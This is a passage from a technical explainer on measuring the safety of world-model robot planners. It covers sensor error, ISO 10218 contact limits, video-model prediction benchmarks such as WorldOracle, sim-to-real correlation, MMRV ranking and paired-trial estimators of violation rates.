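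| Human labels | Spills, breakages and harms that nobody planned to measure | Forces, brief contacts and anything out of view |

A wrist sensor also registers the gripper's own weight and inertia. When a 1 kg gripper brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the sensor reads an extra 5 newtons without any contact, which the software has to subtract. A sensor that takes 100 readings a second will miss a 4-millisecond tap six times out of ten. Motion-capture markers on a wine glass change what the planner's camera sees, so some trials should be run without them.

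The planner, cameras and sensors may each use a separate clock. If two clocks differ by 50 milliseconds and the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, its recorded position relative to the glass is off by more than a centimetre.

People who label the videos shouldn't see the predicted costs, because they could influence borderline decisions. For some hazards, a simple measurement is better than a label. For example, weighing the mug before and after a trip shows how much water it lost, including drops that don't appear on video.

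The experimenter can measure how often the sensors miss violations by causing some on purpose. If the sensors record 36 of 40 deliberate taps, they miss about 10 per cent, so a recorded violation rate of 6 per cent suggests a true rate of about 6.7 per cent. The experimenter can measure the false alarm rate by running the robot in an empty workspace.

### Contact limits in the 2025 standard

The experimenter can decide how much force a wine glass may receive, but a published standard covers contact with people. ISO 10218-2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), applies to industrial robot installations. According to the identical British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the standard now includes the rules for robots working beside people, which used to be in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066.

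IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, lists three ways for a person and a robot to share a space. The person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can monitor its speed and its distance from the person, or the robot can limit its power and force. Robots that limit their power and force usually have no safety fence, so they can touch people, and the standard needs to define how much contact is acceptable.

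The standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body, such as a hand against a table, and keeps pressing. In transient contact, it strikes a part that is free to move away. Annex M gives limits for both, and Annex N covers validation of installations that rely on limited force. Both annexes are guidance, but the annex on separation distances is binding.

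DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German statutory accident insurers, explains where such limits came from. Researchers searched the literature for injury data and set initial limits for impact, clamping force and pressure. A study with the University of Mainz then mapped people's pain thresholds by pressing a small, angular plunger against the body.

Pressure has to be measured separately from force because it also depends on the contact area. A force of 100 newtons gives 10 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres of padding, but 100 newtons per square centimetre through an edge of 1 square centimetre. A wrist sensor gives the same reading in both cases. Vincent and Dossogne (2021), in *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications*, reported that a project to specify test methods for both quantities had been approved. DIN's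 *Collaborative Safety* lists another project, begun in June 2025, on the thresholds themselves, so they may change.

The standard applies to workplaces where only working adults are present. It excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach, such as a robot in a home kitchen. An experimenter can still use its limits for such a robot, but they may be too high for a child or a frail person.

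Contact forces are easiest to measure when the robot repeats a known program, because an engineer can list the places where it might hit someone. That list is much harder to write when a planner chooses a new path at every step, so the speed and force limits belong in a separate controller that can override the planner.

### Testing predictions without an identical restart

A robot arm can return to the same joint angles very precisely, but the mug, the water and the lighting will be slightly different. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that repeated real trials from the same starting condition can have different outcomes.

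A single execution doesn't establish how likely a candidate that passes close to a hazard is to hit it, because the hazard's position varies slightly between repeats. Suppose the plan is for the arm to pass 1 cm from a glass, and the experimenter's placement of the glass varies with a standard deviation of 5 mm. The arm will hit the glass in about 2 per cent of repeats. If the planned gap is only 2 mm, it will hit the glass in about 34 per cent. Executions also take time, and replaying the 3,000 candidates from one SafeDreamer decision at three minutes each would take 150 hours.

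**Near-identical resets** still allow a small paired-candidate test. The experimenter marks the objects' positions, picks perhaps eight candidates and executes each ten times, which takes four hours at the same pace. The experimenter then compares each candidate's violation rate with its predicted cost. The eight should include some that the planner rejected, since otherwise the test can't find false-unsafe predictions. A foam hand and plastic glasses limit the damage, although the model may recognise them less well than real ones.

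**Predicting recorded runs** requires no new robot time. The world model receives the first image of a recording and the actions that followed, and predicts what happened. The experimenter then compares the prediction with the rest of the recording. This works for any recorded action sequence, including failures, but it can't test predictions about actions the robot never carried out.

**Shadow logging** tests the model in its intended setting before it controls anything. A trusted controller or a human operator moves the robot while the planner runs and logs its candidates, predicted costs and preferred plan. The experimenter can then score the model's predictions for the actions the robot took. The preferred plans remain untested unless they match those actions. A careful operator also causes few violations, so this method reveals false alarms more readily than false-safe predictions.

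In all three methods, someone may stop the robot when a collision seems imminent, and nobody then knows whether it would have collided. Counting every such stop as a violation gives an upper estimate of the violation rate, and counting none gives a lower one.

### WorldOracle's comparison with real recordings

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of this kind. It gave seven world models the first image and the recorded actions of real episodes, then compared the generated video with the real one. The test set has 335 episodes, or 9.7 hours.

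| Source of the actions | Episodes | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G2 robot, remote-controlled by people | 100 | 119 s |
| AgiBot G2 robot, controlled by a trained policy | 60 | 23 s |
| YAM robot, remote-controlled by people | 75 | 123 s |
| Human hands | 100 | 125 s |

The tasks are moving fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water and opening or closing drawers. Each episode contains several attempts, and about 40 per cent of attempts in the human-operated episodes fail. Failures include empty grasps, drops, collisions and spills. This makes the data much more useful for safety than recordings of successful work, because a model that always predicts success will often be wrong.

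All seven models generate video. IRASim, Ctrl-World, DreamDojo, Cosmos 3 and GE-Sim 2.0 predicted the robot episodes, and JointControlVideo, OSCAR and Cosmos 3 predicted the human hands. For the AgiBot robot, Duan and colleagues first trained the models on another 1,779 episodes, in which about 20 per cent of attempts failed or went poorly.

They scored the predictions from 0 to 100 in four ways:

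- **Physical state correctness** checks the outcome of each attempt. A language model that can read images, GPT-5.5, wrote statements about the real final image, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper", and then judged whether each was true of the predicted image.
- **Interaction spatial alignment** measures how far the arm and the objects are from their real positions in the image.
- **Key interaction area fidelity** compares the appearance of the arm and the objects, ignoring the background.
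- **Multi-view action coherence** checks the arm's position in three camera views, for models that generate all three.

The table gives the first two scores for the human-operated AgiBot episodes.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, full episode | Alignment, first 30 s | Alignment, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
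| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

GE-Sim 2.0 did best, possibly because it receives the planned arm movements as drawings on the camera image. Its developers had also pretrained it on data from a similar AgiBot robot. On the YAM robot, its lead was smaller, and Cosmos 3 predicted outcomes better over full episodes, scoring 62.9 to GE-Sim 2.0's 49.4.

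### Accurate arms and hallucinated grasps

In one fruit-picking episode, the real gripper closes and misses the fruit. The generated video shows the arm making the same movement, but the gripper lifts the fruit. A planner that relied on this prediction would continue as if the robot held the fruit. With a wine glass, the same mistake could make the video show the gripper holding the glass when the real robot would drop it.

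The alignment scores suggest that such errors are common. Over the first 30 seconds of the AgiBot episodes, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the objects, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. Every model scored lower for objects than for the robot or human hands, across all the robots tested. This is plausible because the actions specify where the arm will go, whereas an object's motion depends on contact, weight and friction.

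Part of the gap may come from the scoring method, however. It matches small patches of the real image to the predicted one and gives lower scores to objects that cover only a few patches. In one control example, the prediction seems to be the real recording itself, because it scored 100 on the other three measures, but its alignment score was only 69.9. The arm scored 100, so the objects must have scored about 40 even though the prediction was apparently perfect. Object scores of 29 and 45 therefore seem less bad than they would if a perfect prediction scored 100.

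The outcome scores are better evidence, and they show that an accurate arm doesn't guarantee an accurate result. In a drawer episode, a prediction with an alignment score of 80.8 left a drawer open that the robot had really closed, and scored 0 for the outcome. On the episodes controlled by a policy, IRASim scored 62.2 for outcomes and GE-Sim 57.0, although GE-Sim was far better aligned. (The difference in outcomes is within the margin of error.)

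The outcome scores may also be too generous. To test the judge, Duan and colleagues replaced 40 final images with earlier ones that contradicted the statement being judged. The score fell by 68 per cent on average, whereas a perfect judge would have lowered it by 100 per cent. The score also averages over every object in the scene, so if a robot drops one of three fruits and the model gets only that one wrong, the prediction still scores 67.

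In 128 pairs of predictions, people's preferences agreed with the four measures 88 to 93 per cent of the time. This supports the rankings, but choosing the better of two videos is easier than deciding whether either is accurate enough to rely on.

### From outcome scores to false-safe rates

WorldOracle shows that current video models can follow a robot's actions and still get the physical consequences wrong, including in failed attempts. It doesn't report how often a predicted success was a real failure, which is the figure closest to a false-safe rate. The released recordings could supply it. Here is an invented result for 100 attempts:

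| | Model predicts failure | Model predicts success |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt really fails** | 15 | 25 |
| **Attempt really succeeds** | 5 | 55 |

The model is right 70 per cent of the time, but 25 of the 80 successes it predicted (31 per cent) were actually failures. As with replayed candidates, that share would shrink if failures were rarer, so it helps to report the share of real failures the model missed as well, which here is 25 of 40.

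Even then, the recordings would contain no measured forces, so a hard squeeze and a gentle one could look identical. The outcome score uses the last image of each attempt, which may show no trace of a brief collision. The alignment score ignores errors of up to 30 pixels. In an image 640 pixels wide that shows 1.2 metres of table, 30 pixels is more than 5 cm, enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

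The test also didn't use a planner to search for actions with low predicted costs, so the results don't include the underestimates that such a search finds. But predicting two minutes of video is much harder than predicting the few seconds that most planners need. GE-Sim's average score on the first three measures was 86.1 over the first 10 seconds and 63.4 over 120 seconds.

None of the seven models is a latent model like V-JEPA 2-AC. To test a latent model on these recordings, an experimenter could have it predict the latents for the recorded actions, use a probe to estimate from those latents whether the robot dropped or spilled something, and compare the estimates with labels from the real video.

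### How well simulated success predicts real success

For several years, researchers have compared robots' success rates in simulation and in the real world. In SIMPLER, a simulated test suite from 2024, the two rates correlated strongly for the robot policies and tasks it covered. The paper attributes the remaining differences to simulated images that don't look like the real camera's and to simulated arms that respond to commands differently from real ones.

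Its successors build the simulation from video of the real workspace. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio and colleagues, 2026) gives the correlations reported for two of them. PolaRiS had an average correlation of 0.9 over six environments and four policies, and SimFoundry had 0.91 over seven tasks and five policies.

Verma and colleagues then tested how much the quality of the reconstruction matters. They built two simulations of the same two-armed robot's workspace. They ran each of two policies on five tasks, with 20 trials per task in each simulation and 20 on the real robot. The careful version used measured object sizes and estimated each object's mass and friction. The default version used sizes judged by eye, gave every object the density of water and filled in the hollows of bowls and mugs.

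| | Careful version | Default version |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real scores | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Average error in score | 7.0 points | 17.5 points |

The difference in error is statistically clear, but ten combinations are too few to establish the difference in correlation. With ten independent points, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. Geometry, physics and background changed together, so the study doesn't show which mattered most. Verma and colleagues work for the company that makes the careful reconstructions. The company also paid for the real trials, though an outside evaluator ran and graded them.

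An automatic check of the settings rejected six complete sets of runs because the simulated camera was at the wrong height, a mistake that was not apparent from the scores.

The scores measure progress on the task. A bottle earns 5 points when the robot lifts it, 8 if it ends up in the bin on its side and 10 if it ends up there upright. The robot loses no points for knocking over another object on the way. The default version could also leave out a hazard completely, because a mug with a filled-in interior can't hold any water to spill.

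### Gemini policies in a generated world

A video generator can replace the physics engine. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, trained Google's Veo 2 video model to predict four camera views from a robot's planned movements. They tested eight versions of a Gemini robot policy in this simulator and checked the results with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot.

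In familiar scenes, the generated world ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. It also predicted which changes to a scene would lower success the most. For the best policy, unfamiliar objects lowered success more than a new background did, and extra objects lowered it the least. The correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86.

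The team then looked for unsafe behaviour by editing hazards into the first image. In the generated videos, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop without removing the scissors on it when told to close the laptop. When the team recreated these scenes with real props, the real robot did the same.

This is good evidence that a video model can find real hazards. It doesn't establish a violation rate, because the team recreated scenes in which the generated robot had already behaved unsafely. Measuring how often the video model misses a violation would require recreating a random sample of the scenes that looked safe. The generated episodes also lasted only eight seconds, people had to score them by eye, and an object appeared from nowhere in one of them.

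A learned simulator may also make the same mistakes as the world-model planner it is used to test, if both learned from similar videos. When the planner wrongly predicts that a grasp will succeed, the grasp could then succeed in the simulator too, and the test would count a false-safe prediction as correct.

### Rank agreement and violations

Choromanski and colleagues measure agreement between rankings with the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which SIMPLER introduced. For *n* policies with real success rates *R*ᵢ,

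$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulation orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}].$$

For each policy, it takes the largest real difference that the simulation got the wrong way round, then averages these. A score of 0 means that the simulation ranks every pair correctly. Here are three hypothetical policies:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real violations | Simulated violations |
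|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 12% | 2% |
| B | 75% | 66% | 4% | 3% |
| C | 50% | 45% | 2% | 5% |

For success, the MMRV is 0 and the correlation is above 0.99, but the simulation exactly reverses the policies' real ranking on violations. This could happen if Policy A is fast and forceful, which helps it finish, and the simulator makes collisions too gentle or misses them. Success often depends on where objects end up, and a robot can correct a small error on the way, but a violation can depend on a few milliseconds of contact, which simulators reproduce less well.

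The MMRV for violations is (10 + 8 + 10)/3 = 9.3 points, or 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every pair is in the wrong order, but the score looks good because the MMRV can never exceed the largest difference between the real rates, which is always small when violations are rare. Reporting the number of pairs in the wrong order as well is clearer.

Rare violations also make it hard to rank policies on real robots. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 2 and 4 per cent requires about 1,100 real trials per policy. Choromanski and colleagues had a similar difficulty with unfamiliar objects, because every policy did so badly that they were hard to tell apart.

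Tuning a simulator to maximize a policy's success may make it less useful for estimating safety violations. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. This is a reasonable way to compensate for unrealistic images, but it could also hide violations that poor lighting causes in reality.

### Correcting a simulated rate with paired trials

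A simulator can help to estimate the real violation rate even if it is biased, provided that the experimenter measures the bias. Badithela and colleagues do this by running some scenes both in reality and in simulation. They used the method for task scores, but it works for violations too. If *yᵢ* is 1 when the robot commits a violation in real scene *i*, *fᵢ* is 1 when it does so in the simulated copy, and *f̃ⱼ* is the result of an additional simulated scene, the estimate is

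$$\hat p = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)}_{\text{average correction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j}_{\text{simulated rate}}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{y-f}^2}{n} + \frac{s_f^2}{N}},$$

where the *s*² terms are the sample variances of the differences and of the additional simulated results. The estimate is right on average, however poor the simulator, as long as the *n* real scenes are a random sample from the same source as the simulated ones.

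Suppose there are 50 paired scenes, three of them with a real violation, and 1,000 additional simulated scenes. The real trials alone give an estimated violation rate of 6 per cent, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Whether the simulated scenes improve this estimate depends on whether the simulator's violations occur in the same scenes as the real ones.

| | Violations in different scenes | Violations in the same scenes |
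|---|---|---|
| Real violations among the pairs | 3 | 3 |
| Simulated violations among the pairs | 1 | 2 |
| Pairs with both | 0 | 2 |
| Pairs that disagree | 4 | 1 |
| Average correction | 4 points | 2 points |
| Rate in 1,000 simulated scenes | 2% | 4% |
| Estimated real rate | 6% | 6% |
| Standard error | 4.0 points | 2.1 points |

In the first case, the four disagreements give the differences a variance of 0.08, so the standard error is √(0.08/50 + 0.02/1,000) ≈ 0.040, and using the simulator has made the estimate worse. In the second case, the single disagreement gives a variance of 0.02, so the standard error is √(0.02/50 + 0.04/1,000) ≈ 0.021. Even a million simulated scenes would reduce it only to 0.020, because the experimenter has only 50 pairs from which to estimate the correction.

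By the same arithmetic, as a rough rule, the simulator helps only if more pairs have a violation in both versions than in simulation alone.

The 2.1-point figure is uncertain because it depends on a single disagreement. With one disagreement in 50 pairs, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 9 per cent. An interval that is valid for small samples, like those Badithela and colleagues use, is better for a safety claim. Their intervals are wider, and with 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the average width of a 90 per cent interval fell only modestly, from 18.7 to 16 points.

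The number of real trials the method saved depended on how strongly the paired scores correlated. It needed over a quarter fewer trials at a correlation of 0.72, over a fifth fewer at 0.59, and no fewer at −0.05. To reduce the effect of chance, they ran each simulated start 20 times with slightly different object positions and averaged the results. An experimenter can average violations in the same way, which makes *fᵢ* a probability.

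The method of control variates avoids most of the damage in the first case by giving the simulated results less weight when they agree poorly with the real ones. Badithela and colleagues warn that its usual intervals can be too narrow in small samples. *X4Val* (2026) trains a neural network to predict the real results, which extends the method to real and simulated scenes that don't match. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) instead treats the estimate as a series of bets informed by the simulator.

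Real trials from one afternoon may share an operator, a table and a slightly misaligned camera. *Physical AI* notes that such trials can be correlated, in which case 50 pairs provide less information than 50 independent pairs would. Spreading the trials over several days and operators helps reduce this correlation. The planner must also have the same settings in both versions, including planning time.

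The estimator can also measure false-safe plans. The robot executes a plan that its planner accepted, without replanning, in reality and in simulation. *y* and *f*, respectively, record whether it violates the constraint. The real robot still needs an emergency stop, and any trial the stop interrupts has an unknown outcome.

### An order for the trials

The safest order starts with tests in which the planner controls nothing and gives it more control as the evidence improves.

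| Stage | What controls the robot | What the experimenter learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruments | Scripted movements | How many deliberate contacts and spills the sensors miss |
| 2. Recorded runs | Nothing moves | Whether the model predicts known failures |
| 3. Simulator | The same scripted movements in both versions | Whether motion, contact and force agree |
| 4. Shadow logging | A trusted controller | How the predictions hold up in the real setting |
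| 5. Near-identical resets | Chosen candidates, at low speed, with foam and plastic objects | Which candidates are false-safe or false-unsafe |
| 6. Random paired scenes | The planner, at its intended speed | The violation rate and the false-safe rate |
| 7. People nearby | The planner, under separate speed and force limits | Whether the results hold when people move unpredictably |

The experimenter should write down in advance what result would stop the sequence at each stage. For instance, if the model misses most of the recorded drops in stage 2, there is little reason to let it carry a glass in stage 5. In World Labs' example of stage 3, a two-armed robot packs a box using the same sequence of actions in simulation and in reality, and the results match closely. For safety, the scripted movements should include some deliberate collisions with soft objects, because a simulator can reproduce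 careful packing and still get impacts wrong.

Simulation can help choose the candidates for stage 5. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes how to use a cheaper system to find scenes where the real one is likely to fail. Those scenes can't count towards the rate in stage 6, which needs a random sample. Even with no violations in fifty stage 6 trials, the true rate could still be almost 6 per cent, which is far too high to move on to trials with people if a violation could injure someone.

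In stage 7, people's safety must not depend on the planner's predictions. The separate controller has to keep speed and force within safe limits even if the planner predicts no contact. Contact within those limits may be harmless, but if the planner predicted none, the experimenter should still record a false-safe prediction.
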